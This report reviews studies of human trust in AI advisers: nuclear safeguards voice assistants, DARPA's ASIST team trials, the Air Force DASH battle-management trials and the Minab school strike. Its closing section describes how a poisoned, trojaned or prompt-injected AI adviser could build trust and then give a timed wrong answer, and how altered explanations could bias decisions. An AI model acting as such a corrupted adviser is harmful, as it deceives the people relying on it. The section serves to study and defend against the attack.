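Inspectors in the field may be jet-lagged, short of time and wearing protective equipment in a noisy building, so Sandia began to study voice assistants, using a simulated one called VAL. *Is this nuclear material secure?* (Divis, Coram and colleagues, 2024) laid the groundwork with a task based on seals, which inspectors attach to containers to show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. A participant looks at a picture of a seal, hears VAL report either signs of tampering or normal wear, and decides whether to leave the seal in place or replace it.

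*Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with this task. One varied how precisely 237 participants heard where the damage was: not at all, by side of the seal ("on the front"), or by exact area ("front lower left"). The other varied how 158 participants heard VAL's confidence: not at all, in words such as "medium confidence", as a percentage rounded to the nearest 5%, or as a percentage such as 64.9%.

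The participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, half of them men and half women, with an average age of about 37. Sandia recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They earned $6 for 15 to 30 minutes' work, plus three cents for each correct decision. Each of them judged 75 seals:

| Condition of the seal | VAL's report | Number of seals | Right decision |
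|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | Tampering | 20 | Replace |
| Tampered with | Normal wear | 5 | Replace |
| Intact | Tampering | 10 | Leave |
| Intact | Normal wear, correct seal number | 32 | Leave |
| Intact | Normal wear, wrong seal number | 8 | Replace |

VAL was right about tampering 80% of the time, or 69% if a wrong seal number also counts as an error. It gave a location or a confidence level only when it reported tampering, and 20 of those 30 reports were correct.

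In *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2024), participants went along with the voice interface VAL on about a third of the seals where it was wrong about tampering. Those who heard a confidence level did so less often and dismissed false reports of tampering faster than those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated VAL's trustworthiness or reliability.

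Location details had almost the opposite effect. Participants who heard them rated VAL slightly higher for trust and reliability, but Gastelum and colleagues cite such explanations as information that can build trust without affecting performance. A designer who relied only on the questionnaire would keep the locations and drop the confidence levels, leaving inspectors with the less useful version.

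Coram and colleagues recommend location details because participants underestimated VAL's reliability, and the details made their ratings more accurate. But more accurate ratings help an inspector little unless they lead to better decisions.

The precision of the information made no significant difference in either experiment. Participants who heard "64.9%" did not behave measurably differently from those who heard "medium confidence". Only about 40 people heard each version of the confidence information, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Most participants preferred exact locations, but preferred confidence to be given in words or round numbers.

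Participants often failed to notice that VAL had read out the wrong seal number, and those who heard either locations or confidence levels missed more of these errors. VAL gave no such details on the trials with wrong numbers, so the information seems to have shifted people's attention towards scratches for the whole session. Coram and colleagues suggest protecting secondary tasks from this effect. One way would be to have the inspector confirm the number before hearing about the seal's condition.

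Every participant in these two experiments heard VAL's reports, so the results show the effect of the extra details but not whether VAL itself helped. Under the formula from the worked example, someone who catches 10 of VAL's 15 errors does better than VAL alone only if they overrule fewer than 10 of its 52 correct reports (leaving aside the wrong seal numbers).

### Repeated measurements

An assistant that is uncertain can also ask for another try. Sandia tested this in two experiments, published in January 2026 as *Second Chances*. When its confidence was low in the seal task, VAL suggested a repeat, required one, or did neither. Participants who heard suggestions trusted VAL more and were better at recognising intact seals that VAL had correctly reported as intact. They were also slower to decide about seals that VAL had wrongly reported as damaged.

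The other experiment used a new task because, as Gastelum and colleagues point out, people could ignore VAL on most of the seals and still do reasonably well. In the new task, VAL reads out how much nuclear material a container holds, and the participant compares this with a list of declared amounts. The measurement isn't shown on the screen, so participants have to rely on a reading they can't check by eye.

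The study compared three versions of VAL. Participants could never repeat a measurement in one, could always repeat it in another, and in the third heard VAL suggest a repeat when a reading was close to the limit or far outside it. Most reported similar levels of trust across the versions, and those who noticed a difference preferred the one with suggestions. Participants also responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended a repeat, but higher compliance is an improvement only if the recommendations were good.

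VAL also sometimes mentioned a container's previous measurement, or whether the container was easy or hard to measure. Neither made a large difference to trust. The researchers also tested changing the precision of the reading, from "3 grams" to "3.094 grams", but those results were still pending in July 2024. They noticed that people preferred having the option to repeat a measurement over being forced to, even when they behaved the same way in both cases.

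### Idaho and Pacific Northwest

Idaho National Laboratory studies trust in AI at nuclear power plants. Its VIPER software diagnoses faults in a plant's cooling-water pumps and uses language models to answer questions about the diagnosis. For *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (2024), Walker, Lin and colleagues asked plant staff and other specialists what they would need to know before trusting VIPER's recommendations, and interviewed specialists about how easy the software was to use.

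These completed studies had the right kind of participants, but they examined design and usability. People may find a tool clear and still accept its wrong diagnoses. Idaho also has a stake in the results, because the company that runs the laboratory owns VIPER and offers licences for it. Walker and colleagues describe building trust as a way to get AI adopted, which differs from calibrating trust because calibration sometimes requires people to trust a system less.

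*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is a literature review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University. Of the 41 papers they found, 21 dealt with the trustworthiness of the system, nine with its performance, six with perceived risk and five with the operator's skill. The researchers also describe two studies in progress, but report no results from either. In one, participants use a simulated plant chatbot that marks its answers with colours, while the researchers record their behaviour, trust and eye movements. The other compares university students with Idaho National Laboratory employees.

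The signal detection paper is also a proposal, not an experiment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues, likewise proposes a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear power. The framework is useful because it includes tests with people as well as of the software, from design through to monitoring.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's work on how analysts read uncertainty is at an earlier stage. *Yes, No, Maybe So* describes a plan to show analysts in one high-stakes workplace several AI outputs with different displays of uncertainty and interview them about their reactions. Interviews could reveal that analysts misread a display in a way the designers hadn't anticipated, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether it changes decisions.

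The laboratory has finished a related experiment on how to restore trust after a mistake. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions; the third answer was wrong. Each participant also got one of three intended remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or some control over the system and a way to give feedback.

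Trust fell immediately after the error, then recovered at the same rate in all three groups, much more slowly than participants' ratings of each answer's reliability. Since everyone received a remedy, the three remedies may have helped equally or not at all. The groups were also small, about 23 people on average, so the study could have missed a modest difference between them.

Martell and colleagues conclude that early errors may do lasting damage and that developers should put accuracy first. But their experiment measured ratings, and as with the unhelpful assistant, people may keep following advice they rate badly. Showing that one early error leads to under-reliance would require a record of people's decisions.

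### When people and AI do better together

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from many experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working separately.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find, read and code new studies and update the analysis as more come out. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used it to combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On a test where that spread is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

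People working with AI did better than people working alone (effect size 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone (−0.35). The corresponding figures in 2024 were 0.64 and −0.23, so more capable AI has not removed this shortfall. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of medical studies, also found that people with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

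Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, include a score for the AI working alone. The other experiments, like Sandia's tests of extra detail in VAL's reports, can't show whether the AI did better with the person's help than it would have alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular job. The automation is another source of error, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

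The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. The arithmetic of the worked example helps to explain this. Sandia's visual search study fits the pattern, because people who scored 79% alone improved with help from a model that was right half the time. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which avoids the need for one to judge the other's answers. This was an association across studies, so tasks that are easy to divide may simply be better suited to cooperation.

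In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the averages are too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether a decision was right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong.

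Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions. With feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.12 above the better of the human or AI alone; without feedback, it scored 0.17 below, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with the combination scoring 0.31 below the better of the two without feedback and 0.30 above with it. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons and is compatible with a small loss.

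None of these studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, so Berger and colleagues' idea is plausible but still needs a direct experiment. Even if they are right, the idea may be hard to apply to nuclear safeguards, because an inspector who wrongly leaves a damaged seal in place may never find out.

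Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This finding and Berger and colleagues' result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If explanations persuade people to follow a strong AI more often, people will score higher, but still below the AI alone if they can't tell when an explanation is wrong.

### What simplified tasks leave out

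Sandia's online experiments were cheap, the researchers knew every right answer, and hundreds of people could take part, whereas real inspectors are few and busy. The experiments needed an assistant that was often wrong. If VAL had made errors on only 1% of the seals, most participants would have seen at most one error in 75 trials, and the researchers could not have measured over-reliance.

But the high rates of error and tampering in the experiment could teach people habits that would be wrong in the field. A third of the seals showed tampering, and two out of three of VAL's warnings were true, so participants were right to take them seriously. If only one seal in 1,000 showed tampering, fewer than one warning in 200 would be true. For the same reason, most of the nuclear classifier's alarms would be false when dangerous conversations are rare.

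The stakes also differed. A wrong decision cost a participant three cents, while an inspector's mistake could hide the theft of nuclear material. It isn't clear which way higher stakes would change the results. Yamani and colleagues cite studies in which higher risk made people rely on automation more and others in which they used it less.

Results also depend on who takes part. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work sites gained less from AI than other participants did. In Sandia's cooling tower task, wrong output hurt novices but not experts. Both findings suggest that studies of online volunteers may understate how much AI advice would help specialists. But volunteers in a session of half an hour or less don't have time to become complacent the way an inspector might after a year with a dependable assistant.

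Idaho's comparison of students with laboratory employees should help show how much expertise matters, but few laboratory employees run a reactor. A stronger test would repeat Sandia's main comparisons with working inspectors, including a group with no assistant, and make tampering so rare that most inspectors never see it. It would need many more trials per person, but inspectors have little time to spare.

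## How mixed teams are tested in simulated missions

Researchers put several people and one or more AI systems into a simulated mission to find problems in how they work together. An inspector working alone with a voice assistant only has to decide whether to believe it, but in a team, even correct advice can fail because it reaches the wrong person, comes too late, or sends someone to do a job that a colleague is already doing.

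### What a team trial adds

Team trials usually give people different roles, so that nobody can finish the mission alone. DARPA funded a series of rescue missions in the video game Minecraft, in which three players searched a partly collapsed building. In one version, only the medic could diagnose injuries and only the engineer could break through rubble. The transporter moved fastest and could tell from a distance whether a room held a victim. Each player therefore had information the others needed, and about 15 minutes to share it and act.

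The players also shared a score, which sometimes gave them a reason to stop what they were doing. In an earlier version, a badly injured victim was worth 50 points and any other victim 10, but all three players had to gather around the badly injured one. A player who found a badly injured victim had to decide whether to call the other two from across the building, which would make them miss the rescues they would have made on their own.

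Researchers record several things because a team can do well on one and badly on another:

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mission score | Points for victims taken to the right place | Whether one strong player carried the team |
| Time | Minutes from receiving a task to finishing a plan | Time spent checking and repairing the plan |
| Errors | Victims treated but never evacuated, or plans that would not work | How serious each error was |
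| Workload | How hard people say they had to work | Whether they used the spare effort for anything |
| Coordination | Requests for help that nobody answered | What teammates understand without saying it |

Researchers also use questionnaires to learn how players view their team. According to *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), the survey in the Minecraft study covered communication, coordination, trust, leadership, confidence in the team and how its members worked together.

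Team trials need many participants because three people produce only one team score. Nancy Cooke, who led Arizona State University's part of the DARPA research, told ASU News that team studies usually have too few participants for strong statistics because it is hard to get everyone together at once (*Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*). Her group recruited players through Minecraft competitions and collected data from 1,160 games.

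### ASIST and the search for a socially intelligent adviser

The Minecraft missions were part of a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). DARPA's *ASIST* describes the aim as AI that can infer what its human partners want and know, predict what they will need, and offer help that suits the situation. Psychologists call the human version of this skill theory of mind.

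Six research groups each built an AI agent. Before letting the agents advise anyone, the programme tested whether they understood the players. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this test, known as Study 2, with 64 teams of three.

The experimenters deliberately created misunderstandings within the teams. All the players left numbered blocks outside rooms as signals. For two of them, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant an ordinary victim. The third player's instructions reversed these meanings. If a colleague left block 1 outside an empty room, the third player would think that someone inside needed help. An agent that accounted for this false belief could predict that the player would go there needlessly.

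Each agent had to predict whether the player would enter such rooms and what the team's final score would be. It also had to infer which meanings each player had learned and which of three incomplete maps each player was looking at. Two or three human observers did the same tasks.

Freeman and colleagues tested the agents on 24 of the 128 missions, which they had held back from the developers. The people beat the average agent on all four tasks, and no agent was consistently better than the others. The agents beat guessing in nearly every case, and their forecasts of the score improved as a mission went on. They came closest to the people on the score and the maps, and fell further behind on false beliefs.

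The comparison was less fair as a test of human against machine reasoning, because the observers watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents read a log of game events. A player who says "I'm going in to get the victim" reveals a false belief immediately. The observers may have reasoned better or just had better information.

### Did the advice in Study 3 help?

In Study 3, the agents sent text messages to the players during the mission. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15 teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had one of the six AI advisers. The AI advisers could see what each player saw, but did not know where all the victims were and could not do rescue work.

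Each team played two 17-minute missions. Rubble fell during the first and blocked some routes, and the shared map went dark for a time during the second. Bendell and colleagues analysed the second mission. They also used questionnaires and a short skills test to sort the teams by how well they were likely to perform.

The researchers then compared the strongest and weakest teams, just over 50 in all. The type of adviser had no clear overall effect on the mission score. But weak teams scored higher with an AI adviser than with none, and gained about as much from it as from a human one. Strong teams may have done slightly worse with an AI adviser. Teams without an adviser lost more time trapped in rooms that one player knew were dangerous.

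The benefit to weak teams is plausible, since they had more mistakes to correct, but the evidence for it comes from few teams. Only 15 of the 113 teams had no adviser, and fewer than half the teams were in the comparison. If the weak teams were spread evenly, only three or four of them played without an adviser. One unusually bad team among them could have made the AI advisers look much more helpful than they were.

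Across all the teams, human advisers did not significantly improve scores either, a result that Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) call surprising in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*. The three players on a team may have been too busy to pay much attention to anyone's messages. The AI advisers' weak results may therefore be due partly to the game, not only to the AI's limits.

Pynadath and colleagues built one of the six agents and report that the 13 teams it advised had the worst mission scores of any group. These teams also had weaker gaming skills to begin with, and the agent sent fewer messages than any other adviser. Yet the same teams scored highest for collective effort, ahead even of the teams with a human adviser, so the agent's ranking depends on which measure is used.

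The team also checked whether individual messages worked. After the agent pointed out that a player kept ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence that the message helped, because 12 or more improvements would happen about 12% of the time if the message did nothing and the frequency was equally likely to rise or fall. The agent also stepped in when things were going badly, and a bad spell often ends by itself. A reminder to help colleagues with unanswered requests was followed by an improvement in only two of 20 missions.

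The content of the messages seems to have mattered. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages from all six agents by type. About 30% were encouragement, such as "Great job", while 6.5% reported progress and only 3% passed on useful information. Teams tended to score higher when a larger share of the messages they received passed on information (a correlation of 0.32) or reported progress (0.25), and lower when a larger share was encouragement (−0.24).

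In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and praised the players 11 times for adapting their behaviour. Together, these messages interrupted the players about every 18 seconds. They could plausibly have done harm, but the correlations can't prove it, because an agent might cheer more when a team is struggling, and the agents that cheered most may have had other faults. A direct test would compare the same agent with and without the encouragement.

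Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that evaluated the agents, told ASU News that their ability to give the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". He described AI as a real-time team member as a future prospect. The agents in Study 3 were much less capable than the language models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what an AI adviser could do now. The programme's data remain more useful. Huang, Freeman and colleagues published the surveys, game records, audio and video in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*. *TRIBE* (2026) uses ASIST data to predict a team's performance from how it communicates.

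### The US Air Force's DASH trials

ASIST's players were mostly young civilians. The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials use serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. An Air Force team that develops command systems leads the trials with the 805th Combat Training Squadron. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing measures how the people perform.

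The Air Force has divided command work into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each of the 2025 trials focused on one of those 13. Six companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas to build AI tools for that kind of decision, while battle managers tried them out.

US and Canadian personnel took part in DASH 1, an April 2025 experiment on working out which actions are possible and permitted against a target or other object. The title of Breaking Defense's article, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, gives the Air Force's headline result.

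In July, DASH 2 moved on to choosing weapons for targets already identified. This can be slow because a battle manager may need to coordinate weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. The Air Force's press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people.

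DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with British personnel as well as Americans and Canadians. The task was to write a whole course of action, such as a plan for a bomber to reach its target with refuelling, electronic jamming and other support. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

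### What the DASH figures compare

The trials are named after human-machine teaming, but their most quoted figures compare machines with people. Of the plans a tool produced, 97% were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The release doesn't give the share of viable plans from people using the tools, which is how the Air Force intends to work. That share may not be close to 97%, because reviews of other experiments have found that people with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

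The speed figures have the same gap. Suppose a tool writes a plan in one minute and an officer needs eight minutes to check it. The pair takes nine minutes, about half the time people take working alone. That would be a useful gain, but much smaller than the "up to 90 percent faster" in the press release.

DASH 2 was better designed in this respect. Its final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, and the 711th collected data on workload and teamwork. The press release omits the workload results, and its figure of under ten seconds is again the time the software took.

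Accounts of DASH 2 also differ on the size of the gain. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trial, said the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. He said it produced 10 options to their three. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, but outsiders cannot tell without a published report.

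More options are also not always better. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The tools therefore ranked their suggestions, and people will mostly look at the top few. It would be more useful to know how often the top suggestion was sound, and how often the officer noticed when it wasn't.

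### What "best in class" hides

Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 3, and the Air Force published only the best tool's success rate. Picking the winner after the event makes any result look better. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 93% by luck alone. The 48% for people, however, seems to be an average. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

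This kind of luck is too small to explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool probably outperformed the people on this task. The other tools' results are unknown, and some of those tools may have done no better than the people.

The winning company also did a lot of work beforehand. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company had cleaned up all the data, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time per plan does not include this work. In a war, new information arrives constantly, and someone would have to keep preparing it.

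The organisers deliberately made conditions hard for the people. The participants had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and cyberattacks, though most knew mainly air operations and one had just two years' training. They often forgot or misremembered the roughly 20 pages they had been given to read in advance, and they did not have their usual classified networks. The software was also new to the scenario, so the comparison was not set up to favour it. But the 48% figure reflects how people plan under stress in an unfamiliar area, and they would probably do better at their normal jobs.

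### Who decided which plans were viable

Breaking Defense says only that "the Air Force" evaluated the plans. Neither its article nor the press release names the judges, explains how they defined "viable", or states how many plans they assessed. If the judges knew which plans came from a machine, their views of the project might have biased them for or against the software.

The Air Force could settle most of this cheaply by putting all the plans into the same format, removing the names and giving them to experienced planners from outside the project. Two planners should judge each plan separately, so that readers can see how often experts agree. Even then, "viable" is a low standard, because two plans can both work even if one loses three more aircraft than the other.

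Claude's account of unusable plans concerned DASH 2, so it does not contradict the 97%. Claude said some of the software's options were not "completely viable", such as a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. This agrees with the official figures for DASH 2, in which one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90%, though that is a prediction.

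DASH 3 did not show that the problem with clouds had been solved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. A closed airfield does not test whether software accounts for an infrared sensor's poor view through cloud. Ohlund said in the press release that weather was not a primary focus, while the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that it was important to include it.

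The DASH 3 release also presents growing trust as a success. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, began as a sceptic and came to trust the system because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" that people could build on. Nguyen's trust may have been well calibrated, since Nguyen trusted the outputs only as a starting point. The Air Force would need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance to find out whether the group's trust was also well calibrated. The War Zone describes a possible case of under-reliance in a DARPA test, in which a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous switched it off before it could help.

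Ohlund was more careful in the interview than in the press release. None of the six companies' tools was ready for use, he told Breaking Defense, and writing a course of action is only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If each step is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, all 13 will be right only about 67% of the time.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force began linking tools for the three decisions that the earlier trials had studied separately. In a larger trial called MASH, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed one company's output to another as input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that Space Force personnel worked alongside the battle managers for the first time.

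Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. The tool probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the team had also had a week of practice, which makes the tool's effect harder to isolate, as it does in SABER. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way.

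The participants in MASH also served as the evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them, changing the software as they complained. This is a very good way to build a tool but a bad way to evaluate it, because the developers see the test and the evaluators have helped design the tool. ASIST kept development and evaluation separate by holding back missions from the developers. The Air Force could do the same by ending each trial with a new scenario and a crew that has never met the developers.

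The Research Laboratory co-led a further DASH trial, announced in September 2026, and used its software to measure crews with and without the companies' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The announcement describes the results as positive but gives no figures for speed, errors or viable plans. Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Real commanders face many such problems, but judges will find it even harder to agree on which plans are good.

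### The Army and other countries

The Army appears less often in this public record. The Army Research Office sponsored part of the ASIST research, including the analysis of encouraging messages. Battle managers in DASH 2 could choose Army missile defence batteries, among other weapons, but the crews came from the Air Force. Officers who ran MASH think its tools would also suit the Army, Navy and Marines, and hope to invite all the services to later trials. Soldiers work with different information and at a different pace, so the results may not apply to them.

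Allied forces have mostly joined American trials. Canada took part in DASH 1 and DASH 3, Britain took part in DASH 3, and four allied countries observed MASH. Members of the Royal Air Force also attended a separate exercise in Nevada in November 2025, described in DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025). That series tests tools that could enter service soon, while DASH explores ideas for later use. DASH is held in an unclassified office, which makes it easier for allies to attend but means that participants don't use real data.

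Brazil's air force funded *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), and military analysts volunteered for the study. The models run without an internet connection, which is sensible for an air base that could lose its connection in a war.

### From the trial to the war

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

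Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

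These accounts can all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software may have displayed the record as designed, and a person may then have relied too much on the software by approving the strike without checking how old the record was.

The pace of the strikes isn't enough to tell whether people had time to check the targets. That also depends on how many people reviewed them and how long they spent on each. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target took people 19 minutes, as a plan did in DASH 3, about 13 crews working around the clock could get through them all.

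The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. To judge whether over-reliance contributed, an outsider would need to know what the system showed about the building, how old that information was, who gave the warnings, and whether those warnings reached the person who approved the strike. It would also help to know how many targets reviewers rejected that day, since a review that rejected none out of 1,000 would probably have been a formality.

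The published DASH results would not have revealed this danger. In DASH 2, the battle managers chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. A plan to bomb a school could count as viable and tactically valid if the aircraft had enough fuel and the weapon suited the building. The Air Force could test for the danger by planting a few out-of-date targets in a scenario and counting how many of those targets crews catch with and without the AI tools.

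## How an attacker can exploit the person in the team

An out-of-date record can get into a targeting system by accident, but an enemy could also plant one and count on the crew to approve the strike. Security researchers usually test a model on its own, and psychologists mostly study advisers that make accidental mistakes, so neither group is likely to find this kind of attack without the other.

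### Why each field misses something

An attacker can mislead a user by changing a model's explanations without changing its answers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to judge, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. Participants saw an AI prediction and a display of how much each fact had contributed to it. The researchers trained a second model to predict how people respond to these displays, then used it to alter the displays so that users would decide against women or Black defendants.

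Rewriting the explanations did not change the predictions, so a security test that checked only the predictions would have found nothing wrong. Yet on three of the four tasks, people who saw the rewritten explanations made clearly less fair decisions on one of two measures. They rated these explanations as no less transparent or useful than genuine ones.

People can also stop an attack that the model misses. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign and accelerates. A driver who is paying attention will brake. A test of the vision system alone would count this as a successful attack and overstate the danger. But people are poor at monitoring reliable automation, so the driver may not be paying attention.

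### How a corrupted adviser uses trust

The attacker first needs some control over the AI adviser, perhaps through poisoned training data, a trojan or instructions hidden in a document it reads. For a while the adviser gives good advice, and its users check it less and less. When an important decision comes up, it gives a wrong answer. It then gives good advice again, so the error looks like an ordinary mistake.

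A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose a user makes ten decisions and learns the right answer after each one. The user's trust in the adviser is:

trust = 5 + right answers so far − 5 × wrong answers so far

The user follows the advice when trust is at least 5, and otherwise decides alone and gets it right. A wrong decision costs 1, except for the tenth, which costs 20. The adviser gives two wrong answers:

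| Timing of the two wrong answers | Wrong answers followed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| First and second decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1.7 on average | 5.5 on average |
| Fifth and tenth decisions | 2 | 21 |

The user will follow a second wrong answer only if the adviser has given at least five right ones. Random errors sometimes come too soon for the user to follow them, and they fall on the tenth decision only one time in five. An attacker who knows which decision matters does almost four times as much damage with the same number of errors.

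Real people don't keep such tidy accounts. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested a similar counting model, in which average trust is:

(1 + a × right answers) / (2 + a × right answers + b × wrong answers)

Here a and b are how strongly a person reacts to successes and failures. The model was worse at predicting how people divided their trust among teammates than the assumption that they trusted everyone equally. A small neural network that used the last five rounds did better. Counting models can explain why timing matters, but they predict a particular user's behavior poorly.

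### The 2025 position paper

Fan and colleagues argue that studies of attacks on AI advisers have to include the user. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, published from 2021 to 2025, and found nine that dealt meaningfully with people. They used keywords and automatic text comparison to narrow the list before checking papers manually, so they probably missed some, but only missing hundreds would change the conclusion.

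They also argue that attacks on a human-AI team limit themselves, because each visible error lowers the user's trust in the AI, and an attacker can't mislead a user who has stopped taking the AI's advice. Time pressure, risk, task difficulty and the user's self-confidence also affect how much people rely on the AI, so an attacker may do best to wait until the user is in a hurry.

The paper's case study is a computer simulation, with no human participants. A simulated user makes ten decisions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, while the user alone is right 90% of the time. The attacker knows exactly how the user's trust works and can corrupt any number of the AI's answers. After each decision:

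new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × score for the latest answer

The user's trust in the AI starts at 0.8, and the user follows its advice when trust is at least 0.7. Two attacks were enough to do the most harm, and further attacks either made no difference or reduced the harm. Two attacks were most harmful when they came at the first and last decisions, with good advice in between, and least harmful when they came in a row.

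This result depends heavily on the settings. To compare the timings, Fan and colleagues gave corrupted answers a score of 0.3 and the others 0.7. If nothing else affects trust, one attack reduces it from 0.8 to the threshold of 0.7, and an immediate second attack reduces it to 0.62. Since uncorrupted answers score only 0.7, trust can then rise towards the threshold but never reach it. Real users may be more forgiving. However, when the researchers varied the threshold and both accuracy rates, the best number of attacks changed only slightly. The user's accuracy affected the damage more than the AI's did.

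Under their formulas, a single early attack can leave the user slightly better off than no attack, because the user stops relying on an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose the user's error rate is 0.1 and the AI's is 0.2. Over ten decisions with no attack, the expected number of errors is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the attack comes on the first decision and the user never trusts the AI again, the number is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If it comes on the last, the number is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

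The order reverses when the AI is more accurate than its user. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the user 80%, an early attack leads to 2.8 errors and a late one to 1.45. An attacker facing a very good AI system might therefore do more harm by making it look unreliable early, so that people reject its correct advice.

### Experiments with corrupted advisers

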